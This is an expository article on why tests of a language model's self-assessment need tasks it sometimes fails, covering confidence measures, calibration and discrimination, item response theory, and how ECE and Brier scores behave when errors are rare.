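# Why testing an AI model's self-assessment requires tasks it sometimes fails

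## What a test of self-assessment compares

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Researchers therefore want to know whether a model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. For each of many tasks, they record whether the model succeeded and how likely it rated its success, then compare the two. If the model succeeds on every task, or fails every one, they can't test whether it rates success as more likely on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong.

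Psychologists call the same ability in people metacognition. In *The future of metacognition research*, Katyal and Fleming (2024) describe an observation that opens John Flavell's 1979 paper on the subject. Older children who had studied for a while and said they were ready usually recalled everything, while younger children who said they were ready usually were not. Remembering the material is a first-order task, and judging whether one will remember it is a second-order task. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call these type 1 and type 2 tasks. For a language model, the first-order task may be to answer a trivia question or fix a bug in a program, and the second-order task is to estimate the chance that its answer or fix is right.

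Research on language models uses the word "metacognition" more loosely. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found no agreed definition. Many papers apply the term to a model that merely revises its own output, and one applies it to a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. The survey separates monitoring, which is judging one's own performance, from control, which is acting on that judgement. Tests of self-assessment concern monitoring, so metacognition here means a model's ability to judge how likely its answers or attempts are to succeed.

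### Where the confidence comes from

Researchers need to express a model's self-assessment as a number before they can compare it with results. That number is the model's confidence, its estimate of the probability that it is right, and researchers get it in three main ways.

The simplest way to get a model's self-assessment is to ask for it. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a model a question and its earlier answer, then asks it to pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Other prompts ask for a percentage.

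Confidence can also come from token probabilities. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence. For longer answers, researchers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that an answer does not score low just for being long. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes a variant in which the model answers and a separate prompt then asks whether that answer is true. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to "true" rather than "false".

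Confidence can also be measured from agreement among repeated answers. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines it as the share of sampled answers that match the most frequent one. If seven of ten samples give the answer Paris, the confidence in Paris is 70%. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 ways of measuring confidence, of which 13 rely on agreement, ten on token probabilities and four on what the model states.

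These measures of confidence can differ even for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer, its grade and its stated confidence fixed, and varied only the text before the answer when they measured token probabilities. Across five models and four question sets, the average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that originally produced the answer. The change also altered how the answers ranked by token confidence, which separated right from wrong answers less well than stated confidence after the bare question but better after the original prompt. Steyvers and Peters report that studies consistently find token probabilities better than stated confidence at making this distinction, but Kim and Kang's result suggests that this depends a good deal on how token probabilities are measured. Any finding about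 a model's self-assessment therefore depends on the method as well as the model.

The comparison also depends on when the model's confidence is measured. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, distinguish confidence in advance, based only on the task description, from confidence after the fact, when there is an answer to inspect. They asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 Python programming tasks. For models that reason before they reply, they set the reasoning allowance to zero, because such a model could otherwise solve the whole task in its hidden reasoning before giving its forecast. Tasks with many steps also allow judgements along the way. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) estimates at each step the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, given everything so far, rather than whether the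 current step is correct, since a long task often has several acceptable next steps.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A common score for calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. Discrimination, which psychologists often call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its average level. A common score for discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

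Calibration and discrimination can each fail without the other. For example, a model that gives 90% confidence to every answer and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated. But it has no discrimination, because its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Its confidence scores can't help a user find the 10% of answers that are wrong.

The sorting model follows an example that Fleming and Lau give for a person taking a quiz. The model gets 60% of its answers right, and gives 90% confidence to each right answer and 80% to each wrong one. Every right answer gets higher confidence than every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1. But its confidence averages 86%, which is 26 points above its accuracy, and a user who believes its 80% confidence will trust answers that are always wrong. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean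 and Servajean, 2026) gives a more extreme version, with 100% confidence for right answers and 99% for wrong ones.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Anyone who has the sorting model's record can relabel its 90% as 100% and its 80% as 0%, which makes its calibration perfect and leaves its discrimination perfect. Li and Steyvers (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that developers can often correct calibration after training, whereas better discrimination typically requires a change to the model's architecture or training. Relabelling cannot improve the constant model's discrimination, because the model gives the same number for every answer. Its calibration also depends on how hard the tasks are. On a harder set, where it got half its answers right, the same 90% would be 40 points too high.

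Real models usually show some of both faults. Steyvers and Peters give the example of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which was overconfident on a set of multiple-choice questions and had an AUROC of 0.778. All models Barkan and colleagues tested on Python tasks overestimated their success rate, though most discriminated better than chance.

### Pass rates and the competence boundary

Successes need to be measured as carefully as confidence, because a model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents (models that work through a task with software tools) ten times on each of 500 real programming problems. In one case, two runs of the same model on the same problem diverged at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness from the choice of tokens. Their first 93 tokens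 were identical, but at the 94th, one run continued with "search" and the other with "check". The runs then looked in different places, and only one fixed the bug.

A task's item pass rate is the probability that a given model succeeds on any one attempt. Set accuracy is the share of tasks in a set that the model gets right. A set accuracy of 50% can come from 100 tasks that each have a 50% pass rate, or from 50 tasks the model always passes and 50 it always fails. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) makes the general point that the average alone does not show how success probabilities vary from task to task.

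On the 50 certain passes and 50 certain failures, a model with perfect knowledge of its own abilities would forecast 100% and 0%, giving an AUROC of 1. On the 100 coin flips, it would forecast 50% every time, which is perfectly calibrated but gives an AUROC of 0.5. An examiner who looked only at the AUROC would conclude that the model had no self-knowledge. Judgements made after the attempt can partly overcome this limit, because the finished work may contain signs of how that attempt went.

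Actual sets of tasks fall between these extremes, some of them nearer to the coin flips than one might expect. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized model with downloadable weights, had a set accuracy of 51.70%. It passed 89.35% of the tasks at least once and only 10.93% every time, so its results were mixed on nearly four-fifths of the set. If every task had been a certain pass or a certain failure, both figures would have been 51.70%. Claude Opus 5 was steadier, passing 47.53% of the tasks on all 20 attempts with a set accuracy of 66.50%. Models also differed in steadiness on the 25 banking tasks of *Bank-World* (2026). In one setting, with eight attempts per task, Grok had mixed results on 19 tasks and Opus on 11.

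A model's competence boundary is the range of difficulty in which it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and it is specific to that model at that time. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on the kind of business tasks that Li and colleagues used. Among 104 banking-support tasks, the observed pass rate rose on 69, fell on 28 and stayed the same on seven. Some of that movement is noise, since only 46 of the changes had 95% intervals that excluded zero, but a set of tasks chosen to fit the old model would fit the new one differently. Finding the boundary also takes many attempts at each task. A task with a true pass rate of 5% will produce 20 failures in a row about 36% of the time, which would make it look impossible for the model.

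When nearly all the tasks in a set are easy for the model, the test suffers a ceiling effect, a loss of information because nearly every answer is right. A floor effect is the loss of information when nearly every answer is wrong or no better than guessing. Suppose a model gets 990 of 1,000 questions right. Any conclusion about its confidence when it is wrong then rests on ten answers. If the model gave 99% confidence to all 1,000 answers, it would show no calibration error, even if it had no ability to notice a mistake. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns that a measurement of metacognition may come out high by accident on an easy task.

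### What depends on the answer, and the claim to test

A model's confidence often determines whether it should act at all. Liu and colleagues write that a system in a clinic may need to answer "I don't know" and pass the case to a clinician. An agent at a computer terminal could use a forecast of its own success to decide how much effort to spend or whether to hand the task to a stronger model, but the models in *Blind Spots* (2026) overestimated their success by 13 to 41 percentage points. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that a model could do about half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 hardly lowered its confidence as failures accumulated, and it made a profit of about zero. When a person makes the final decision,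 an AI adviser's discrimination, meaning how well its confidence separates its correct answers from its errors, can matter more than its accuracy. Li and Steyvers derived conditions under which people decide better with a less accurate adviser that discriminates well, and an experiment with 110 participants supported this.

The claim that testing a model's self-assessment requires tasks it sometimes fails has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that researchers can test calibration only at intermediate failure rates, and that comparing confidence with success is uninformative at other rates. The weak version is that tasks the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails are the most informative, especially about discrimination, but that a test with very few failures or very few successes still provides some information. One argument for the claim comes from item response theory,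 a family of statistical models that give the chance of success from a test-taker's ability and an item's difficulty.

The strong form has an obvious counterexample. If a model reports 90% confidence on every task and fails them all, its calibration is plainly bad, and we can tell without seeing it succeed. Both forms also leave unclear whether the failure rate applies to each task or to the whole set. A set of 50 tasks the model always passes and 50 it always fails has an intermediate failure rate, but it contains no task that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

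## What item response theory shows, and where its argument stops

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners want to estimate a candidate's ability from as few questions as possible. It places the candidate's ability, θ, and the difficulty of each question or item, b, on the same scale. In the one-parameter logistic model, which Georg Rasch proposed in 1960, the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them:

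P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, P is 0.5. A candidate whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, rising to 88% at two units and 95% at three. The two-parameter model replaces θ − b with a(θ − b), where a sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Psychometricians call a the item's "discrimination", but "steepness" is a safer word here because a doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

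### What one answer reveals about ability

Fisher information measures how much one observation narrows the estimate of an unknown quantity. Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models*, give it for a single answer as

I(θ) = (dP/dθ)² / (P(1 − P))

The numerator is the squared rate at which the chance of success changes with ability. If two candidates of different ability have almost the same chance on an item, their answers can hardly tell them apart. The denominator is the variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome, which is the noise. For the logistic curve, dP/dθ = aP(1 − P), so

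I(θ) = a²P²(1 − P)² / (P(1 − P)) = a²P(1 − P)

Near certainty the noise almost disappears. But the slope shrinks just as fast and enters the formula squared, so the information disappears too.

With a = 1, an item that the candidate passes half the time gives 0.25 units of information. An item with a 95% pass rate gives 0.0475, and one with a 99% pass rate gives 0.0099. One item at 50% therefore gives about as much information as five items at 95%, or 25 at 99%. The curve is symmetric, so items at 5% and 1% give the same amounts as items at 95% and 99%. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to decide when to stop testing a language model. After 100 items at 50%, the standard error is 0.2 units. After 100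 items at 99%, it is 1.0, and a difference in ability of that size can change the chance of passing an item from 50% to 73%.

Steeper items provide more information near the boundary and less far from it. At the boundary, an item with a = 3 provides nine times as much information as one with a = 1. Three units away, it provides 0.001, compared with 0.045 for the shallower item.

The best items for one model are therefore poor items for another. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted the two-parameter item response model to the results of 102 language models, then simulated one language model improving over 50 stages of training. The most informative questions in HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, were very easy at the start and very hard at the end. For this reason, adaptive tests choose each item to match the current estimate of ability.

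These curves fit language models imperfectly. Balkır and colleagues had to drop items on which weaker models scored higher than stronger ones, a pattern that no curve rising with ability can describe. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, cites two studies in which item response theory worked poorly on language models, and notes that the randomness of their answers makes it hard for any method to judge items from few responses. The exact figures above depend on the logistic curve, but near-certain outcomes reveal little about ability under any smooth curve that flattens quickly enough at its ends.

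### Guessing moves the peak

A candidate who knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing evenly. The three-parameter model adds this floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When some right answers are lucky guesses, a right answer is weaker evidence of ability. Chang and Ying give the difficulty at which an item is most informative. Substituting that difficulty into the item's response curve gives an accuracy of (1 + √(1 + 8c)) / 4, where c is the probability of getting the item right by guessing.

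| Question format | Guessing floor c | Most informative accuracy | Information there (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| Four options | 0.25 | 68% | 0.155 |
| True or false | 0.50 | 81% | 0.090 |

Nearly all the loss of information occurs on hard questions. At 95% accuracy, a four-option question carries 0.046 units, almost the same as a free-answer question. At 30% accuracy it carries 0.010, about as little as a free-answer question with a 99% pass rate. A model that scores 30% on a four-option test is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

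The correction assumes that a model without the answer guesses evenly among the options, but some models don't. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes a three-option question on which a model chose B in all five samples, though the right answer was A. A model guessing evenly would choose B all five times only about once in 243 tries. On such a question, the pass rate can fall well below the guessing floor because the model consistently chooses the same wrong answer instead of guessing.

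### Average confidence is easiest to check at the extremes

The formula a²P(1 − P) measures how much an item tells us about a model's ability, and it does not include confidence. Applying it to self-assessment means assuming that the items that tell us most about a model's ability also tell us most about whether its confidence is right, which is false for the simplest test of confidence.

The simplest test compares a model's average confidence with its success rate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the success rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives its standard error as √(p(1 − p)/n) for n independent right-or-wrong answers. The standard error is largest at a success rate of 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. Reducing it to one percentage point takes 2,500 answers at 50%, 475 at 95% and 99 at 99%. The ratios are again about five and 25, but here the easy items need fewer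 answers.

Suppose a model's average confidence is four points above its true accuracy, and a researcher has 400 answers. If the accuracy is 50%, the standard error is 2.5 points and the gap could easily be chance. If the accuracy is 95% and the confidence 99%, the standard error is 1.1 points, and the gap is nearly four times the standard error. Constant failure can be even clearer evidence of overconfidence. If 90% confidence were justified, the probability of ten independent failures in a row would be one in ten billion.

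Barkan and colleagues measured overconfidence this way. They used 1,140 Python tasks, so the standard error of the success rate is at most 1.5 points, and a five-point gap would show up however hard the tasks were.

Both calculations use the same answers, but one estimates the success rate, p, and the other estimates the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)). The information from one answer is 1/(p(1 − p)) for the success rate and p(1 − p) for the log-odds. Item response theory measures ability on the log-odds scale, which magnifies differences between success rates near 0% or 100%. A change from 98% to 99% halves the failures, and on the log-odds scale it is about as large as a change from 50% to 67%.

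The right scale depends on how the confidence will be used. If a user wants to know how many of the next 1,000 answers will be right, percentage points are the natural unit, and a nearly perfect model is easy to check. If a system runs unattended and failures are serious, it may matter more whether the model fails twice as often as its stated confidence implies. A model that is 98% accurate but states 99% confidence does, but this is hard to detect with 400 answers because the standard error is 0.7 percentage points.

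### The calibration regression

Matching averages also leaves open whether the model is more confident on the answers it gets right. To test that, statisticians fit a curve that relates success to confidence answer by answer. If C is the confidence and P the probability of being right, the calibration regression is

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α + β · ln(C/(1 − C))

Perfect calibration gives α = 0 and β = 1. If β is 0.5 and α is 0, answers given at 90% confidence are right 75% of the time and answers given at 10% are right 25% of the time, so the model's confidence is too extreme. If β is 0, success does not depend on confidence. With β held at 1, a negative α means that the model is overconfident overall, and a positive α means that it is underconfident, because its success rate is higher than its confidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives the opposite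 interpretation of the sign, which does not fit this equation.

Medical researchers use the same regression to check models that predict a patient's risk. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, derive how precisely n cases determine α and β. For a well-calibrated model, their formulas can be rearranged as

information about α (with β held at 1) = n × average of p(1 − p)

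information about β = n × average of p(1 − p) × spread

The spread is the variance of the confidence on the log-odds scale, with each answer weighted by p(1 − p), the same factor that appears in item response theory. Estimating the slope also requires answers at different levels of confidence, because a line through a single point can have any slope.

The table applies the second formula to 1,000 answers from a well-calibrated model, with half the answers at each of two confidence levels.

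| Confidence levels | Average p(1 − p) | Expected failures | Standard error of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% only | 0.250 | 500 | no estimate possible |
| 30% and 70% | 0.210 | 500 | 0.08 |
| 18% and 82% | 0.148 | 500 | 0.05 |
| 8% and 92% | 0.074 | 500 | 0.05 |
| 1% and 99% | 0.010 | 500 | 0.07 |
| 95% and 99% | 0.029 | 30 | 0.30 |

The first row is the competence boundary in its narrowest sense. Every answer has the greatest possible weight, but together the answers provide no information about the slope. The last row is an easy test, with a set accuracy of 97%. Its 95% interval for β runs from about 0.4 to 1.6, which is consistent with confidence that is far too extreme or far too cautious.

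The tasks in the row for 1% and 99% determine the slope slightly better than those at 30% and 70%, even though nearly all of them are close to a sure pass or a sure failure. This fits poorly with the claim that a test needs tasks the model sometimes fails, although the set as a whole contains plenty of failures, and the model's confidence separates them from the successes. The row's figure is also somewhat optimistic, because the estimate depends on about ten unexpected results: five failures at 99% confidence and five successes at 1%.

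### Both sides of the boundary

Statisticians have worked out where to place trials on a logistic curve. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, illustrate this with insecticide doses and the share of beetles that die. Doses that kill nearly all the beetles, or nearly none, provide almost no information about the curve. A dose that kills half of them determines the curve's position but not its steepness.

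A D-optimal design minimises the joint uncertainty about a curve's position and slope. For a logistic curve, it puts half the trials where the success rate is 17.6% and half where it is 82.4%. These points lie at equal distances x on either side of the centre, with x = 1.54 chosen to maximise x · p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. A larger x gives more leverage on the slope but reduces p(1 − p), the weight of each trial. *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (2009) proves more generally that optimal designs for the logistic model need only two symmetric points. A design meant to estimate only the slope maximises x² · p(1 − p) instead, which moves the points out to about 8% and 92% and makes the position less certain.

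Researchers who test self-assessment have less control than researchers who set doses, because they choose the tasks but not the confidence the model states. If a model states 90% on every task, its confidence doesn't vary, so researchers cannot estimate β, whatever the model's pass rates.

An optimal design also requires a good guess about the curve before the data are in. Atkinson and Woods calculate that if the curve is four times as steep as the researcher expected, the design needs about 17 times as many trials as the best one, because the chosen doses are so far from the centre that the outcomes are nearly certain. If the curve is a quarter as steep as expected, the doses are too close to the centre, but the design needs only about 2.4 times as many trials as the best one. A researcher who is unsure where a model's boundary lies should therefore choose tasks closer to the estimated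 centre. As a general guide, Atkinson and Woods recommend success rates between 15% and 85%.

Two levels of confidence are too few for a practical test, because a line fits any two points, whatever the shape of the curve. Even with many levels, a good fit can mislead. *X-CAL* (2021), which concerns predictions of survival times, constructs badly calibrated models whose best-fit line still has a slope of about 1 and an intercept of 0, because errors in different parts of the curve cancel.

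The precision of the estimate of β depends more on the number of failures than on the number of answers. Reducing the standard error of β to 0.15 takes about 130 answers at confidence levels of 18% and 82%, including 65 failures. On an easier test, with confidence levels of 95% and 99%, it takes about 4,000 answers, or 30 times as many, but these include 120 failures, less than twice as many.

Medical rules of thumb are also based on the number of cases with each outcome. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, report a common minimum of 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it for the calibration slope, and 200 of each for a full calibration curve. By the lower standard, a language model that gets 50% of the tasks right needs 200 tasks, and one that gets 99% right needs 10,000.

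Riley and colleagues consider such rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on how the predictions are distributed. *External validation of clinical prediction models* adds that even 200 cases of each outcome can leave calibration estimates imprecise. Small samples also give imprecise estimates when the failure rate is moderate. Riley and colleagues simulated studies of 100 covid-19 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated, using a model perfectly calibrated by construction. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the estimated rate of deterioration ranged from about 60% to 100% across the simulated studies.

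### What a model could foresee before an attempt

Randomness also limits how accurate a forecast made before the attempt can be, even with perfect self-knowledge. The variance of the outcomes measures the size of this limit.

Let pᵢ be the item pass rate of task i, and p̄ the average over the set. The outcome of one attempt at a randomly chosen task is 1 or 0, with variance p̄(1 − p̄). The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) equals p̄ minus the average of pᵢ², and the average of pᵢ² equals p̄² plus the variance of the pass rates. Rearranged, this gives

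p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first part comes from differences between tasks and the second from luck within a task. Miller and Wang use this split to put error bars on test scores. It also limits how accurate self-assessment can be, because a forecast based on the task alone can account for only the first part. All the sets below have 50% accuracy and therefore a total variance of 0.25.

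| Pass rates in the set | Between tasks (foreseeable) | Within tasks (luck) |
|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half 30%, half 70% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Wang's fit to real tests | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Half 0%, half 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

On the set of tasks with success rates of 30% and 70%, a model with perfect self-knowledge would forecast exactly those probabilities. Its forecasts would have an average squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a model that always forecast 50%, and an AUROC of only 0.70.

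Real task sets may leave more to predict than that. Wang found that pass rates across a test follow the distribution Beta(p̄, 1 − p̄) quite closely, where p̄ is the average accuracy. At 50% accuracy this distribution is U-shaped, with many tasks near 0% or 100%. At any accuracy, half the variance in outcomes is between tasks, so a model could in principle predict about half of it.

The split also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Miller describes a true-or-false test where pass rates at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so every pass rate above 50% becomes 100% and every one below becomes 0%. Accuracy stays at 50%, but the variance between tasks triples from 1/12 to 1/4 and the luck disappears. The model's knowledge hasn't changed, but its successes are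 now fully predictable in principle. Wang found a milder version of this effect when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning. Most of the variance came from luck within questions at temperature 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Measurements of self-assessment taken at different temperatures are therefore hard to compare.

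Researchers can reduce the effect of luck by giving the model several attempts at each task and comparing its forecast with the share it passes. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicts the expected success rate separately from the outcome of a single attempt, and *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* scores stated probabilities against accuracy over repeated samples. Averaging over K attempts per task divides the variance due to luck by K. On the set with pass rates of 30% and 70%, five attempts reduce it from 0.21 to 0.042, which is still about as large as the foreseeable part, and 20 attempts reduce it to about 0.01.

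### The form of the claim that survives

Evaluators can detect a gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy at any failure rate, so the strong claim that calibration can be tested only at intermediate failure rates is false. A gap of a given size in percentage points is easiest to detect when the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Item response theory does not contradict this, because its theorem is about ability, not calibration.

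The weak claim holds for the slope of the calibration curve and for discrimination, but the requirement applies to the set of tasks rather than to each task. The set needs a good number of both successes and failures, and the tasks must differ enough for the model's confidence to vary with them. A set in which the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at every task meets only the first condition.

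A mix of tasks the model always passes and tasks it always fails meets both conditions, but it is a weak test of self-knowledge, since the model might only need to tell very easy tasks from very hard ones. It also doesn't test whether the model passes 70% of the tasks on which it reports 70% confidence. Pass rates of around 20% and 80% are a reasonable compromise. With half the tasks at each rate, the foreseeable variance is 0.09, more than twice that of the set at 30% and 70%, and each answer has 64% of the weight it would have at a 50% pass rate.

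## How each confidence score behaves when errors or successes are rare

Tests of language models usually report summary scores rather than a fitted calibration curve, and rare errors affect each score differently. Suppose a model gives 100% confidence to three-quarters of its right answers and a quarter of its wrong ones, and 80% confidence to the rest. If these proportions stay the same while the model's accuracy changes, any change in a score comes only from the mix of right and wrong answers.

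### Expected calibration error

To compute the ECE, researchers sort N answers into bins of similar confidence. If bin b holds n_b answers, with accuracy acc_b and average confidence conf_b, then

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

The ECE compares average confidence with accuracy within each bin, so it doesn't measure whether accuracy differs between bins. A model that gives the same confidence q to every answer fills only one bin, so its ECE is |p̄ − q|, where p̄ is its accuracy on the whole set. If q equals p̄, the model gets a perfect score of zero, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

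On an easy test, a model can get a low ECE without estimating its own accuracy. If it always reports 100% confidence, its ECE is 1 − p̄, which is 0.50 at 50% accuracy but only 0.03 at 97%. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE in this way. On a very hard test, only a model that reports confidence near 0% gets the same benefit. A model that always reports 100% and gets 3% right has an ECE of 0.97.

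Models whose confidence varies also benefit from high accuracy. Let μ₁ be a model's average confidence on right answers and μ₀ its average on wrong ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show that if confidence is too high in every bin,

ECE = μ₀ − p̄(1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

For the two-level model, μ₁ is 0.95 and μ₀ is 0.85, so its ECE is 0.85 − 0.9p̄. ECE therefore falls from 0.40 at 50% accuracy to 0.13 at 80% and 0.04 at 90%, although the model has become no better at recognising its mistakes. The formula stops applying above about 92% accuracy, where the model is right more than 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern across 40 comparisons between stronger and weaker models, or between more and less reasoning by the same model. The differences in accuracy and ECE had a correlation of −0.67, so a larger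 lead in accuracy tended to come with a larger apparent lead in calibration.

The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives 91% confidence to half its answers and gets 99% of those right, and gives 99% confidence to the other half and gets 91% of those right. It is more confident in the half it gets wrong more often, and its AUROC is 0.29. But if both halves fall into one bin that runs from 90% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 95% and the ECE is zero. With a separate bin for each half, the ECE would be 0.08. Easy tests make this cancellation more likely because they put most answers in the top bin. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) recommends bins with equal numbers of answers instead of equal widths.

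Small samples raise the ECE. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy in each bin will differ from its confidence by chance, and because the ECE uses the absolute value of each difference, positive and negative differences don't cancel out. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 200 answers, all with confidence close to 50%, sorted into ten bins of 20. Its ECE will average about 0.09. With confidence close to 95% the average is 0.036, and with confidence close to 99% it is 0.016. A model that always reports 100% confidence but is right 99% of the time would average 0.01, which is lower than the perfectly calibrated model's ECE at the same accuracy.

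Roelofs and colleagues simulated how large a calibration error must be to be detectable, using a version of the score that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. With confidence spread evenly from 0% to 100%, detecting an error of two points took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect only errors above ten points. Comparing average confidence with accuracy takes far fewer answers, but it misses overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out.

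*The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows how sample size affects ECE for a real language model, DeepSeek-8B, on WinoBias, a test of gender bias. The average ECE was 0.263 in samples of 50 questions and 0.240 in samples of 500, and the standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. All the samples came from the same 771 questions, so the samples of 500 overlapped heavily, and 0.008 understates how much ECE would vary on new questions.

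Roelofs and colleagues and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) found that this upward bias is worst for the best-calibrated models. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) reduces it by subtracting an estimate of the error expected by chance. Without such a correction, tests reject well-calibrated models too often, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, though the corrected score can be slightly negative. *V-ECE* (2026) instead uses separate data to learn where the model's confidence is too high or too low. These methods reduce the bias, but they can't expose a model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its accuracy on the set, because its ECE really is zero.

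### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and zᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower Brier score is better. Unlike the ECE, the Brier score measures discrimination as well as calibration, and Murphy's 1973 decomposition separates the two.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives it in a few steps. Take a group k of answers that all have confidence c_k, and let q_k be the share that are right. Each right answer costs (1 − c_k)² and each wrong one costs c_k², so the average cost in the group is

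q_k(1 − c_k)² + (1 − q_k)c_k² = (c_k − q_k)² + q_k(1 − q_k)

The first term on the right is the calibration gap, and the second is the variance of outcomes within the group. Averaged over groups, the variance within groups equals the total variance, p̄(1 − p̄), minus the variance between groups. If w_k is the share of answers in group k, then

Brier = Σ w_k(c_k − q_k)² − Σ w_k(q_k − p̄)² + p̄(1 − p̄)

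The three parts are the calibration error, the resolution and the uncertainty. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. It is the variance, across tasks, of the actual success rate at each task's confidence level. Uncertainty depends only on the model's accuracy on the whole task set. As *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out, it equals the score of a forecaster who always gives the average success rate, so a model beats that forecaster only if its resolution exceeds its calibration error.

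The variance within groups can't be negative, so resolution can't exceed p̄(1 − p̄). Self-knowledge can therefore improve the Brier score by at most 0.25 at 50% accuracy, 0.0475 at 95% and 0.0099 at 99%. The limits at 5% and 1% accuracy are the same as at 95% and 99%. The limit is lower for forecasts made before the attempt, because the model can't predict random variation between attempts at the same task.

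At 99% accuracy, a model that reports 100% confidence in every correct answer and 0% in every wrong one scores 0, one that always reports 99% scores 0.0099, and one that always reports 100% scores 0.0100. At 50% accuracy, the first model still scores 0, but constant confidence of 50% scores 0.25 and constant confidence of 100% scores 0.50. High accuracy also leaves little to gain from declining to answer, so *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) used only its harder tasks to test whether language models would abstain from questions they were likely to get wrong.

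Resolution falls even faster than its maximum. For the two-level model, it is 0.0625 at 50% accuracy (25% of the maximum), 0.0028 at 95% (6%) and 0.00013 at 99% (1.3%). If a model's rates of reporting each confidence level on right and wrong answers stay fixed, the difference between each group's accuracy and the average is roughly proportional to p̄(1 − p̄), and resolution is the average of the squared differences. Dividing resolution by its maximum therefore does not make tests of different difficulty comparable.

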